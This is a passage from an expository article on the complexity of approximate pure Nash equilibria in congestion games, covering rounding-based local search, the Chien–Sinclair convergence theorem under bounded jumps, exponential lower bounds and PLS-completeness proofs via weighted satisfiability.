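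4. If the true cost falls below $K/2$, return to step 1. If no neighbour is better at the rounded costs, stop.

Each improvement lowers the rounded cost by at least $q$. A round starts from a rounded cost of at most $K + Nq$, so it has at most $(K+Nq)/q = 3N + 2N/\epsilon$ improvements. The true cost at least halves from one round to the next, so there are at most about $\log_2 \Phi_0$ rounds, where $\Phi_0$ is the starting cost. The total number of improvements is therefore at most proportional to $\tfrac{N}{\epsilon}\log \Phi_0$ for small $\epsilon$.

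Rounding adds at most $Nq$ to the cost of any solution. When the search stops, no neighbour has a lower rounded cost, so no neighbour's true cost is lower by more than $Nq$. The final solution costs at least $K/2$, so $Nq$ is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ times that cost. Each neighbour therefore costs at least $1/(1+\epsilon)$ times as much as the final solution, as the definition requires.

Rosenthal's potential has this form. The items are the $nm$ latency values $f_e(1), \dots, f_e(n)$ of each resource $e$, and a state with $x$ players on $e$ selects the first $x$ of that resource's values. Rounding the items therefore means that the players make improvement moves in a game with rounded latencies.

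Orlin and colleagues also proved that if the search procedure can only recognise $\delta$-local optima, a variation of the method finds a $(\delta+\epsilon)$-local optimum. Clemente and Prokopyev extended the method to problems where computing a solution's objective value means solving a second, possibly hard, optimisation problem. In their experiments, their version was much faster than standard local search and found solutions of comparable quality, but only when they combined the rounding with approximate answers to the second problem.

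An $\epsilon$-local optimum has a nearly minimal potential only compared with its neighbours. In the square with four edges of weight 1, for example, one exact equilibrium has a potential of 2, while the lowest potential is 0. If every local optimum under a problem's neighbourhoods is also a global optimum, Orlin and colleagues' method finds a solution whose cost is within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the best. Neighbourhoods defined by single-player moves don't have this property in general.

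### Skipping gains below a fixed amount

For an additive $\epsilon$-equilibrium, a player moves only if the move saves that player more than $\epsilon$. Each such move lowers the potential by more than $\epsilon$, so the number of moves is less than

$$\frac{\Phi_0 - \Phi_{\min}}{\epsilon}.$$

If all latencies lie between 0 and $F$, the potential lies between 0 and $nmF$, so there are at most $nmF/\epsilon$ moves. This bound is polynomial in the size of the game as long as $F/\epsilon$ is. Ten players with ten resources and latencies between 0 and 1 reach an additive 0.01-equilibrium within 10,000 moves. If the latencies go up to a billion and players move for any saving of more than 1, the bound is a hundred billion moves.

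A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the dependence on $F/\epsilon$. If all latencies are whole numbers, so are all savings, and a player who cannot save more than $\tfrac12$ cannot save anything. Every additive $\tfrac12$-equilibrium is therefore exact. An algorithm with a running time polynomial in the number of digits of $F/\epsilon$ would then find exact equilibria in polynomial time, which would make every problem in PLS solvable in polynomial time.

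According to *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020), "$\epsilon$-Nash" often refers to the additive measure. Chien and Sinclair's $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, however, is relative.

A nearly minimal potential guarantees an additive equilibrium. In an $\epsilon$-local optimum $S$, a single move can lower the potential by at most $\tfrac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\Phi(S)$, so no player can reduce their latency by more than that. But $\Phi(S)$ depends on everyone's latencies, so a player whose own latency is very small may still be able to reduce it by a large factor.

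### Two players with very different costs

Suppose Player 1 has only one strategy, a resource that costs 1,000,000. Player 2 is using a resource that costs 100 and could switch to one that costs 1. The players share no resources, and all latencies are constant.

The potential is 1,000,100 and its minimum is 1,000,001, so the state is within 0.01 percent of the minimum over all states. It is an $\epsilon$-local optimum for $\epsilon = 0.0001$, and a search with that accuracy would stop here. But Player 2 could reduce its cost by a factor of 100 by switching strategies, so the state is a 100-approximate equilibrium and no better. Its additive error is 99, which is tiny relative to Player 1's cost but almost all of Player 2's.

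If Player 1's cost rises to $10^{12}$, nothing changes for Player 2, but the potential is now within a relative $10^{-10}$ of its minimum. To make Player 2 move, we would have to choose $\epsilon$ below about $10^{-10}$, and the bound on the number of moves grows like $1/\epsilon$. In general, $\epsilon$ must be smaller than the smallest saving available to any dissatisfied player, measured as a share of the potential. When latencies have many digits, that share can be exponentially small, which makes the bound exponentially large.

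Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi conclude that Orlin and colleagues' method applies to congestion games but gives an approximate local optimum of the potential, not an approximate equilibrium. With a single player, like the traveller with 30 stages, the two are the same because the potential is that player's cost. With several players, a $\rho$-move must reduce the mover's cost by a large factor but may reduce the potential by very little, so the logarithmic count no longer works. Caragiannis and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting players into blocks of similar cost.

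A low total cost does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium either. In the example, the players' total cost is 1,000,100, and the minimum is 1,000,001. Caragiannis and colleagues cite work by Fanelli, Flammini and Moscardelli on games with linear latencies, in which best responses bring the total cost within a constant factor of the minimum after a number of moves almost linear in the number of players. They add that the states reached this way need not be approximate equilibria.

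### Adding a constant changes the factor

A $\rho$-approximate equilibrium compares each player's cost with the cost that player could get by switching strategies, so Player 1's fortune no longer matters. But the factor also depends on costs that the player cannot avoid, such as the fixed fee of 97 in the three-player game. The Max-Cut game, with its latencies $w(x-1)$, shows how strong this effect can be.

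If the latency is changed to $wx$, player $v$'s cost rises in every state by $W$, the total weight of the edges at $v$, because $v$ uses exactly one resource for each of these edges on either side. The savings from switching sides stay the same, so the improvement moves and exact equilibria do too, and finding an exact equilibrium is still PLS-complete. But a player's cost is now $w$ for each cut edge and $2w$ for each uncut edge, which is between $W$ and $2W$ in total. Switching sides can at most halve this cost, so every state is a 2-approximate equilibrium.

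In the triangle with weights $ab = 3$, $bc = 2$ and $ac = 1$, the smallest factor $\rho$ for each cut is as follows:

| Cut | Largest saving | Smallest factor with $w(x-1)$ | Smallest factor with $wx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three together | 5 | none | 2 |
| $c$ alone | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| $a$ alone | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| $b$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the latency $w(x-1)$, the state with all three vertices together is not an approximate equilibrium for any factor, because each player could reduce a positive cost to 0. In the cut that isolates $c$, player $a$ could reduce its cost from 3 to 1 in the first game and from 7 to 5 in the second. No player could reduce its cost by more than 2 from this cut in either game.

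We can convert one factor into the other exactly. Let $u$ be the weight of a player's uncut edges and $k$ the weight of their cut edges, so that $W = u + k$. Changing sides exchanges $u$ and $k$. With the latency $wx$, the player has no $\rho$-move if $W + u \leq \rho(W + k)$, and for $\rho < 2$ this is the same as

$$u \leq \frac{2\rho - 1}{2 - \rho}\,k.$$

If a state's approximation factor is above 1, it increases when the latency changes from $wx$ to $w(x-1)$. A factor of 1.1 becomes 1.33, 1.5 becomes 4, and the new factor grows without limit as the original approaches 2. Near 1 the two factors are close, since $1+\epsilon$ becomes roughly $1+3\epsilon$. An efficient method that reaches every factor above 1 in one version of the game would therefore do so in the other.

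A larger constant makes even approximation factors near 1 meaningless. With the latency $w(x+99)$, each player's total latency is between $100W$ and $101W$, so every state is a 1.01-approximate equilibrium, although exact equilibria are as hard to find as before.

These conversions require all of a player's strategies to contain the same number of resources. In a road network, charging the same fee on every road raises the cost of a three-road route more than a two-road route, so it can change which route a player prefers and therefore the equilibria.

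Besides distorting the factor, subtracting constants can make costs negative, and an exact equilibrium may then fail the condition for an approximate one. If a player's current cost is $-10$ and the best alternative is $-9$, the player has no reason to move. Yet the condition for a 1.2-approximate equilibrium fails, because $-10$ is greater than $1.2 \times (-9) = -10.8$. The relative measure makes sense only if costs cannot be negative. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium* (2011) accordingly lists non-negative latencies as one of the three conditions under which Chien and Sinclair proved fast convergence.

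An approximation factor that is achievable in polynomial time in one model may be hard to achieve in another, even if latencies are non-negative in both. Caragiannis and colleagues can find a $(2+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time when latencies are linear with non-negative coefficients, such as $wx$. They also prove that if linear latencies may have a negative constant term, as in $w(x-1)$, finding a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any polynomial-time computable factor $\rho$, even if every player's total latency is always non-negative.

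For the Max-Cut game with latency $wx$, the guarantee of $2+\epsilon$ rules out no states, because every assignment of players to sides already satisfies it. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi improved the factor for linear latencies to $1.61+\epsilon$, which rules out some states. By the formula above, it corresponds to a factor of about 5.7 with latency $w(x-1)$. A factor of 1.61 in one model can therefore be a weaker guarantee than a factor of 3 in another, so it is useful to first compare any factor with what an arbitrary state of the same game achieves.

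## When do players who ignore small gains settle quickly?

In the last section's two-player example, Player 2 could cut its cost from 100 to 1 while the potential fell by less than 0.01 percent. If such moves could keep happening, players who respond only to large relative savings might still take exponentially long to settle. Chien and Sinclair (conference version 2007, journal version 2011) found conditions under which this cannot happen.

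Their players make only *$\epsilon$-moves*, changes of strategy that save the mover more than a share $\epsilon$ of their current cost. This is a $\rho$-move with $\rho = 1/(1-\epsilon)$, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives $\rho \approx 1.11$. Play stops when nobody has an $\epsilon$-move, so the final state is a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium. Players need to know only their own costs to follow this rule, whereas the search of Orlin and colleagues would require them to know the value of the potential.

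The theorem has two main conditions. The game must be symmetric, and its latencies, which are positive whole numbers that never fall as users arrive, must have *$\alpha$-bounded jumps*:

$$f_e(x+1) \leq \alpha f_e(x) \quad \text{for every resource } e \text{ and every } x \geq 1.$$

Adding one user therefore multiplies a latency by at most $\alpha$. Linear latencies with non-negative coefficients satisfy this condition with $\alpha = 2$, and polynomials of degree $d$ satisfy it with $\alpha = 2^d$. The exponential latency $\alpha^x$ also satisfies it. The Max-Cut latency $w(x-1)$ does not, because it rises from 0 to $w$ when the second user arrives.

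### Why every move lowers the potential by a fair share

Suppose that, whenever several players have $\epsilon$-moves, the one with the largest relative saving goes first. Let player $i$ move next, adopting the strategy $s_i'$ and changing the state from $S$ to $S'$. Because the game is symmetric, any other player $j$ could have adopted $s_i'$ instead of $i$, which would have led to a state $S''$.

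The first step is to compare the costs the two players would incur by using the same strategy. Let $e$ be a resource in $s_i'$ with $n_e$ users in state $S$.

- If $i$ was already using $e$, then $i$ pays $f_e(n_e)$ after the move. Player $j$ might be a new user and pay $f_e(n_e+1)$, which is at most $\alpha f_e(n_e)$.
- If $i$ was not using $e$, then $i$ pays $f_e(n_e+1)$, and $j$ would pay no more than that.

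Adding up the resources gives $c_j(S'') \leq \alpha\, c_i(S')$.

In the road network from S to T, for example, Player 1 starts on S–X–Y–T, Player 2 on S–X–T and Player 3 on S–Y–T, with costs of 9, 5 and 9. Switching to S–X–T would cut Player 1's cost by a third, to 6, but Player 3's by only a ninth, to 8. The difference arises on the road from S to X, where Player 1 is already one of two users and her cost would stay at 3. Player 3 would be a third user, with a cost of 5. Under the new rule Player 1 moves first, and her move produces an equilibrium. When Player 3 moved first, the game took two moves to reach one.

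The second step uses the order of play. Player $j$'s relative saving from copying cannot exceed $i$'s relative saving. If copying is an $\epsilon$-move for $j$, then $i$ went first because $i$'s relative saving was at least as large. If it is not, $j$ would save at most a share $\epsilon$, and $i$ saves more than that. So

$$\frac{c_j(S'')}{c_j(S)} \geq \frac{c_i(S')}{c_i(S)}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad c_j(S) \leq \frac{c_j(S'')}{c_i(S')}\, c_i(S) \leq \alpha\, c_i(S).$$

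No player's cost is more than $\alpha$ times the mover's cost before the move. This excludes the two-player example, where the mover's cost was a ten-thousandth of the other player's.

The potential is at most the players' total cost, so $\Phi(S) \leq n\alpha\, c_i(S)$. The move lowers the potential by exactly what $i$ saves, which is more than $\epsilon\, c_i(S)$. Combining the two,

$$\Phi(S) - \Phi(S') > \epsilon\, c_i(S) \geq \frac{\epsilon}{n\alpha}\,\Phi(S).$$

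Each move thus multiplies the potential by less than $1 - \epsilon/(n\alpha)$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon/(n\alpha)}$. If no player's cost can exceed $C$, the potential starts at $nC$ or less, and it never drops below 1. The number of moves is therefore less than

$$\frac{n\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\ln(nC).$$

With ten players, ten resources, latencies of up to a billion, $\alpha = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the players settle in fewer than 5,066 moves from any starting state. The limit for unrestricted improvement moves was $10^{11}$. With latencies of up to a billion billion, the bound of 5,066 rises only to 9,211. Halving $\epsilon$ doubles the bound.

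### A game whose exact equilibria are hard to find

The theorem covers some games whose exact equilibria are PLS-complete to find. Chien and Sinclair start from Fabrikant and colleagues' game of three-vertex groups, in which a resource has latency 0 for one or two users and a weight $w$ for three. They add $w$ to each latency, making it $w$ for one or two users and $2w$ for three. The equilibria stay the same because both of a player's strategies contain equally many resources. To make the game symmetric, they add tags as Fabrikant and colleagues did, but with a latency of $D$ for one user and $2D$ for more, where $D$ exceeds twice the number of groups times the largest weight. Every latency now has a 2-bounded jump, and exact equilibria are still hard to find. From some states, every sequence of improvement moves to an exact equilibrium is exponentially long.

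The $\epsilon$-moves end quickly in this game. Its highest potential is at most three times its lowest, so $\ln 3$ can replace the logarithm in the bound, and the players make at most about $2.2\,n/\epsilon$ moves whatever the weights. For 100 players and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 22,000 moves.

Chien and Sinclair warn, however, that the approximate equilibria of the altered game may bear little relation to those of the original. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and a vertex belongs to five of them. Its player can save at most five times the largest weight by changing sides, but the tag alone costs more than 2,000 times the largest weight, so the player can reduce its total cost by less than 0.25 percent. Once every player has a separate tag, *any* placement of such vertices is an approximate equilibrium for $\epsilon = 0.01$. The large unavoidable cost has the same effect as the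 constants added to the Max-Cut game. The example therefore proves that fast convergence and PLS-complete exact equilibria can occur in the same game, but it gives no useful approximate solution to the underlying local search problem. The guarantee means more in games whose players had the same options from the outset and no unavoidable cost that is much larger than their other costs.

### Other orders of play

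Letting the player with the largest relative saving go first requires some coordination. Chien and Sinclair show that the same bound holds under two other rules.

Suppose the player $i$ with the largest *absolute* saving moves first, changing the state from $S$ to $S'$, and consider any other player $j$. If $j$ has an $\epsilon$-move, $i$ saves at least as much as $j$ could have saved, which is more than $\epsilon\, c_j(S)$. If $j$ has no $\epsilon$-move, switching to $i$'s new strategy would reduce $j$'s cost by at most a fraction $\epsilon$, so $(1-\epsilon)\,c_j(S) \leq \alpha\, c_i(S') < \alpha(1-\epsilon)\,c_i(S)$. Then $c_j(S) < \alpha\, c_i(S)$, and $i$ saves more than $\tfrac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,c_j(S)$. In both cases $i$ saves at least $\tfrac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,c_j(S)$. Since the player with the highest cost has cost at least $\Phi(S)/n$, the move lowers $\Phi$ by at least a fraction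 $\tfrac{\epsilon}{\alpha n}$, as before.

If the player with the highest cost among those with an $\epsilon$-move goes first, any player with a higher cost than the mover has no $\epsilon$-move. The inequality above then shows again that this player's cost is less than $\alpha$ times the mover's.

An adversary may even choose the order, so long as every player gets a turn at least once in every $T$ steps. A turn is only an opportunity, and a player without an $\epsilon$-move passes. Play then ends within

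$$\left\lceil \frac{n(\alpha+1)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}\,\ln(nC) \right\rceil T$$

turns. In the ten-player example, taking turns in a fixed rotation gives at most 84,430 turns, many of which may be passes.

The proof follows the player $h$ who has the highest cost at the start of a period of $T$ turns. The danger is that players with low costs keep moving while $h$ waits. If $h$ has an $\epsilon$-move when its turn comes, that move lowers the potential by more than a share $\epsilon$ of $h$'s cost at that time. If $h$ has none, every other player's cost is at least $(1-\epsilon)/\alpha$ times $h$'s, since otherwise copying one of them would be an $\epsilon$-move for $h$. Any player who moved shortly before, or who moves next, therefore had a substantial cost too.

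But $h$'s cost may have fallen during the wait, which can happen only if other players left resources that $h$ uses. The first player to leave such a resource had a cost of at least the resource's original latency, so moving cut that player's cost by at least $\epsilon$ times that latency. The departures therefore lowered the potential by at least $\epsilon$ times the fall in $h$'s cost. In all cases the potential falls by at least a fraction $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/((\alpha+1)n)$ in each period.

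Without the requirement of regular turns, the adversary could keep high-cost players waiting while low-cost players move, and the argument would give no bound. The rules that select the mover by savings or cost do not need this requirement, because they ensure that the mover's saving is large enough. Under the rule of largest relative saving, some players may never move.

Chien and Sinclair also let each player have a personal threshold. One might move only for savings above 10 percent and another for 0.1 percent. The most demanding player could be expected to keep everyone else busy, but this does not happen under the rule of largest relative saving. Count the steps at which some player with a threshold of at least $\epsilon$ has a worthwhile move. There are at most

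$$\frac{n\alpha}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon_{\max})}\,\ln(nC)$$

of them, rounded up, where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest threshold in the game. If the most tolerant players in the ten-player example have a threshold of 0.1, they are dissatisfied at no more than 5,629 steps, even if all the others chase every saving. Those steps may come very late, though. In one of Chien and Sinclair's games, $n$ players with a threshold of zero start exponentially far from their equilibrium, and one more tolerant player gets a worthwhile move only after they have reached it. The result also depends on the order of play, and it can fail if the player with the highest cost goes first.

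### What fails without symmetry or bounded jumps

In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies, so $j$ can copy $i$. In the two-player example, the player whose cost is 1,000,000 would switch to the resource with cost 1 if it were available to them. All latencies in that example are constant, so $\alpha = 1$, and in a symmetric version a move that saves 99 percent of the mover's cost would reduce the potential by at least 49.5 percent.

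Bounded jumps limit the delay a player can incur by copying another player's strategy. Without them, symmetry is almost useless as a condition, because tags can make any congestion game symmetric, so a theorem for all symmetric games would cover every congestion game. Chien and Sinclair therefore regard bounded jumps as part of a stronger notion of symmetry, in which no player can block another from using a resource.

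An occupied tag deters a second user only if the extra charge exceeds anything that player could save elsewhere. Under the condition, the charge can rise only from $D$ to $\alpha D$, so $(\alpha-1)D$ must exceed that saving. Every player therefore has to incur a large charge $D$ from the start, which makes the remaining savings small in relative terms.

Players still settle quickly if a few resources violate the bounded-jump condition. Suppose one resource has an arbitrary latency. Other players may not be able to copy a move at a similar latency if the mover uses this resource both before and after the move, since a copier might have to join it as an additional user. But for players who keep using the resource, it adds the same latency to every strategy they are considering, so their moves form a smaller game with bounded jumps. Play in that smaller game must soon stop or produce a move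 that anyone could copy. Chien and Sinclair repeat this argument for $k$ exceptional resources, which raises the original bound to the power $2^k$.

This bound is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but it grows extremely fast with $k$. In the ten-player example, it is about 26 million moves with one exceptional resource and about $6.6 \times 10^{14}$ with two, which exceeds the limit of $10^{11}$ for arbitrary improvement moves. The exponent is $k$ instead of $2^k$ if each strategy contains at most one exceptional resource. This happens when the exceptional resources are tags that divide the players into a few classes, each with its own list of strategies.

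The theorem also requires all latencies to have the same sign. In *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues extended fast convergence to symmetric bounded-jump games in which every resource rewards its users. If a game may contain both costs and rewards, finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PLS-complete, even when each latency keeps the same sign. This is because rewards can undo the bounded-jump condition. Adding a large constant $M$ to a resource's latency makes its relative jumps small, and adding a companion resource with constant latency $-M$ to every strategy that contains the first resource restores all players' original costs. The same trick allows tags to lock players out without a large net cost.

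Neither symmetry nor bounded jumps are needed when the number of players is constant. In that case, Chakraborty and Khanna (2009) proved in *Nash Dynamics in Constant Player and Bounded Jump Congestion Games*, every sequence of $(1+\epsilon)$-moves ends after a number of steps polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the input. This covers the three-player road networks of Ackermann and Skopalik, whose exact equilibria are PLS-complete to find. The result gives an efficient algorithm whenever players can quickly find a $(1+\epsilon)$-move, as they can in a road network.

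### Exponentially long play in asymmetric games

When there are many players with different strategy lists, bounded jumps alone do not guarantee fast convergence. In *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, Skopalik and Vöcking (2007) announced games with $n$ players, a number of resources proportional to $n$, and bounded jumps, in which some state is exponentially far from every approximate equilibrium. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* gives the full result that every sequence of approximate improvement moves from such a state to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long, regardless of the order in which players move.

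*Computing Pure Nash and Strong Equilibria in Bottleneck Congestion Games* (Harks, Hoefer and colleagues, 2010) describes the construction in detail for any factor $\rho > 2$. The construction works like the binary counter of the timid traveller, except that each digit is a separate group of players, and every move cuts the mover's cost by a factor of at least $\rho$.

There are $N$ groups, each with one main player and eight blockers. The main player of group $i$ has nine strategies. When the group is at rest, the main player uses the first strategy, which costs $\delta^i$, where $\delta = 10\rho^9$. The main player of group $i+1$ can start a run of group $i$ by joining the resource in that strategy, which raises its cost to $9\rho^9\delta^i$. The other eight strategies cost about $8\rho^8\delta^i$, $7\rho^7\delta^i$ and so on down to $\rho\,\delta^i$. The blockers occupy resources that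 force the main player to move through these strategies one at a time instead of going straight to the cheapest. In its third and seventh strategies, the main player joins the resource that starts a run of group $i-1$, and blockers in that group keep it there until their group's run is nearly complete. When the main player of group $i+1$ leaves the resource in group $i$'s first strategy, that strategy costs $\delta^i$ again. Group $i$'s main player returns to it, saving another factor of $\rho$, and is ready for a second run.

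So each group runs twice for every run of the group above it. If only the top group is active at the start, group $i$ runs $2^{N-i}$ times. With 30 groups (270 players), the lowest group runs 536,870,912 times.

This happens for the same reason that the potential argument failed earlier. A main player in group $i+1$ has costs on the scale of $\delta^{i+1}$, so the resource shared with group $i$ hardly matters to that player. For the main player of group $i$, the same resource multiplies the cost by $9\rho^9$. Every descent in a higher group can therefore undo all the cost reductions in a lower group while the potential still falls. The higher player cannot copy the lower player's low-cost strategy because it is not one of the higher player's available strategies.

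The jumps in this game are bounded by the constant $\delta^3$, which does not depend on the number of players but is very large, about $7.6 \times 10^{15}$ for $\rho = 3$. The construction therefore does not apply to linear latencies, for which one more user at most doubles the cost. Adding tags would make the game symmetric, but Harks and colleagues note that the jumps would then exceed every bound polynomial in the number of players, since otherwise the result would contradict Chien and Sinclair's theorem.

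Chakraborty and Khanna proved a lower bound for much weaker approximation. If $\beta$ bounds the jumps, some games have an exponentially long sequence of best responses that does not reach an approximate equilibrium for any factor up to $\beta^{o(n/\log n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. Only some sequences in these games are long. By contrast, a $\beta^{2n}$-approximate equilibrium is at most $n$ best responses away. It is reached once each player has responded once, because the others' later moves can raise the cost of a player's chosen strategy by a factor of at most $\beta^n$ and lower the cost of any alternative by at most the same factor. With ten players and $\beta = 2$, this guarantees only that no player can cut their cost by a factor of more than 1,048,576.

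### Slow play does not make the search hard

The game with 30 groups has an exact equilibrium that is easy to write down. The main player of the top group plays the ninth strategy, that group's seventh and eighth blockers play their second strategies, and everyone else plays their first. The game has a bad starting state, but an algorithm can start elsewhere.

As with exact equilibria, the exponential lower bound is unconditional, meaning it holds whether or not PLS-complete problems can be solved efficiently, but it applies only to methods that follow the players' moves. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) gives another example of how the speed of play can differ from the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. It compares ordinary improvement moves with a stricter version that leads to perfect equilibria, which remain stable when other players occasionally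 make mistakes. Every pure perfect equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, so finding a perfect one is at least as hard as finding any. Yet the stricter moves reach equilibrium exponentially faster than ordinary ones in some games, and exponentially more slowly in others. These results are also unconditional.

In asymmetric games with bounded jumps, play is known to be slow, but it was unclear for some time how hard it is to find an approximate equilibrium. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that this problem is PLS-complete in general congestion games, but in 2011 Magniez and colleagues still described the complexity of the asymmetric case as wide open. In their introduction, Harks and colleagues list approximate equilibria of asymmetric bounded-jump bottleneck games, where a player's cost is that of their worst resource, among the PLS-complete cases. However, their corollary for those games establishes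 only that the sequences of moves are long.

Players can also reach states of low total cost before they reach an equilibrium. According to *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, they do so quickly in many asymmetric games if everyone regularly gets a turn. Caragiannis and colleagues found that in asymmetric games with polynomial latencies of constant degree, a short sequence of best responses leads to a constant-factor equilibrium if an algorithm chooses the starting state and the order in which the players move.

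## Can even a very weak form of equilibrium be intractable?

Exponentially long play rules out only the methods that follow the players' moves. Skopalik and Vöcking's main theorem, in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, covers every method. It shows that finding a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any local search problem in PLS, for every polynomial-time computable factor $\rho > 1$. This holds even when latencies are non-negative and never decrease. The factor can be 1.01, a million, or $2^n$ in a game with $n$ players. With a factor of a million, a state counts as stable even if some player could cut a cost of 1,000,000 to 1. The problem belongs to PLS because local search can ignore every move that is not a $\rho$-move.

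### Games without small gains

The proof builds games in which any player who can improve at all can improve by more than a factor $\rho$. Every $\rho$-approximate equilibrium of such a game is therefore exact, so the hardness of finding exact equilibria carries over to approximate ones.

Skopalik and Vöcking sketched their construction in a 2007 talk. They start from FLIP, a local search problem on Boolean circuits, and represent each gate of the circuit by a player who chooses between 0 and 1. Costs at each gate are at least $\rho^2$ times those at the gates that depend on it. A gate player therefore responds to the players who supply the gate's inputs and can ignore the players who use its output.

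This arrangement makes it difficult to feed the circuit's output back into its input. The output players are meant to push the input players towards a better neighbour of the current input, which the circuit computes. The input players would not react, because their costs are the largest in the game and the output players' costs are the smallest. Skopalik and Vöcking added "clock" players with very large costs, who together represent a number and push the input players to flip as they count it down. Another player, the controller, works with several copies of the circuit to keep the clock's number from falling below the value of the current input. The clock can then stop only when no single-bit flip of the input gives a lower value, which is a local optimum of the circuit.

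A simpler idea would be to reuse Fabrikant and colleagues' reduction, in which players are the variables of a logical formula and resources are its clauses. A *clause* is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "$x$ or not $y$", and it fails when all of its conditions are false. Each player's cost is the total weight of the failing clauses that contain their variable. Suppose the clause "$x$" has weight 2, "not $x$" has weight 2, "$x$ or $y$" has weight 1 and "not $y$" has weight 8. If both variables are false, player $x$ has cost $2 + 1 = 3$ and could lower it to 2 by switching to true. This state is therefore a 1.5-approximate equilibrium but not an exact one. When weights are close together, finding an approximate equilibrium may not solve the original problem about the formula.

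### A shorter proof

Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, remove this room by spreading the weights out. They take a formula whose clauses each have at most four conditions, number the clauses from 0 to $m-1$, and give clause $j$ the weight $2^j$. The task is to find an assignment of true and false for which no change to a single variable raises the total weight of the clauses that hold. They prove that this problem, LocalLexMax-4-SAT, is PLS-complete.

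A power of 2 is larger than the sum of all smaller ones, so the heaviest clause that starts to hold or fail decides whether a change is an improvement, just as the first differing letter decides the order of two words in a dictionary. The exact weights don't matter as long as each exceeds the sum of the smaller ones, so we can replace $2^j$ by $(1+\rho)^j$. For $\rho = 2$ and four clauses, the weights are 27, 9, 3 and 1. Each is more than twice the sum of the smaller ones, since $27 > 2 \times 13$, $9 > 2 \times 4$ and $3 > 2 \times 1$.

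The formula becomes a congestion game as follows:

1. Each variable is a player with two strategies, true and false.
2. Each clause is a resource. A player uses it when their current choice makes their own condition in it false.
3. A clause with $k$ conditions costs nothing while it has fewer than $k$ users. With $k$ users, all its conditions are false, and clause $j$ costs each of them $(1+\rho)^j$.

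Here is a game with three players and $\rho = 2$:

| Clause | Cost if it fails | $x$ uses it when | $y$ uses it when | $z$ uses it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ or $y$ | 27 | $x$ is false | $y$ is false | – |
| not $x$, or $z$ | 9 | $x$ is true | – | $z$ is false |
| not $x$, or not $z$ | 3 | $x$ is true | – | $z$ is true |
| not $x$, or not $y$ | 1 | $x$ is true | $y$ is true | – |

If every player starts with false, only the first clause fails, and $x$ and $y$ each have cost 27. If $x$ switches to true, the second clause fails instead, so $x$ and $z$ each have cost 9. If $z$ then switches to true, the third clause fails instead, so both have cost 3, and no player can gain by moving alone. If $y$ had moved first, all four clauses would have held and every cost would have been 0. Each of these moves divides the mover's cost by at least 3.

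The same holds in general, with a factor above $\rho$. Suppose player $x$ can lower their cost by switching, and let $j$ be the heaviest clause that the switch changes. Clause $j$ must have failed before and must hold afterwards, since otherwise the switch would have raised $x$'s cost. So $x$ was paying at least $(1+\rho)^j$. After the switch, no heavier clause that contains $x$ can be failing. If it had failed before, the switch would have made it hold, and if it had held before, it would now have changed, but $j$ is the heaviest clause that changes. The most that $x$ can pay now is the total weight of all clauses lighter than $j$:

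$$1 + (1+\rho) + \dots + (1+\rho)^{j-1} = \frac{(1+\rho)^j - 1}{\rho} < \frac{(1+\rho)^j}{\rho}.$$

With $j = 3$ and $\rho = 2$, the cost falls from at least 27 to at most 13, so every improvement move is a $\rho$-move. The $\rho$-approximate equilibria are then exactly the assignments that solve LocalLexMax-4-SAT.

The weights are enormous but take little space to write down. For $\rho = 100$ and 1,000 clauses, the heaviest weight has 2,003 digits. The game is also simple, with at most four possible users per resource and only two strategies per player. In the earlier reductions, the number of strategies grows with the circuit. The reduction is tight, so some starting states are exponentially far from every approximate equilibrium.

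Most of this proof shows that LocalLexMax-4-SAT is PLS-complete. Scheder and Tantow build on a 1989 construction by Mark Krentel. The formula's variables describe two copies of a FLIP circuit, each of which also computes the best neighbour of its input, and a switch variable marks one copy as active. The heaviest clauses require the active copy's gates to be correct, and the next heaviest reward a large output from it. Lighter clauses require the inactive copy to take the proposed neighbour as its input, and the lightest require the inactive copy's gates to be correct. Local search then evaluates the neighbour in the inactive copy and flips the switch if the neighbour's output is better. A clause that checks a gate involves the gate's two inputs, its output and the switch, so it has four literals.

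Krentel's formula has ties because each output bit needs one clause for each copy, and the two clauses must have equal weight. If the clause for one copy were heavier, a better output further down the list might not flip the switch. Scheder and Tantow broke the ties by adding a separate record of the active copy's output. The record and the switch must then change together, which takes more than one flip, so Scheder and Tantow also added helper variables that suspend one clause while the two change in turn.

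The formula cannot be much simpler. If every clause has at most two conditions, there is a fast test for whether a set of clauses can all hold together. One can then find the best assignment by going through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that is compatible with those already kept. A similar method solves local Max-Cut when the edge weights are powers of 2, so spreading out the weights of the Max-Cut game would have made the game easy instead of hard to approximate. With four conditions in a clause, the compatibility test is NP-hard. Scheder and Tantow leave the case of three conditions open.

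### How steep must the latencies be?

In these games, the last user to arrive raises a latency from 0 to $(1+\rho)^j$. The zeros are not essential. Scheder and Tantow add players with a single strategy until every clause can have exactly four users, and then give clause $j$ the latency

$$f_j(x) = (1+\rho)^{mx+j}.$$

With four clauses and $\rho = 2$, clause 0 costs each user 81 with one user, 6,561 with two, 531,441 with three and 43,046,721 with four. Clause 3, the most important, costs each user 14,348,907 with three users. Any failing clause therefore still costs more than any clause that holds, and the earlier argument still applies.

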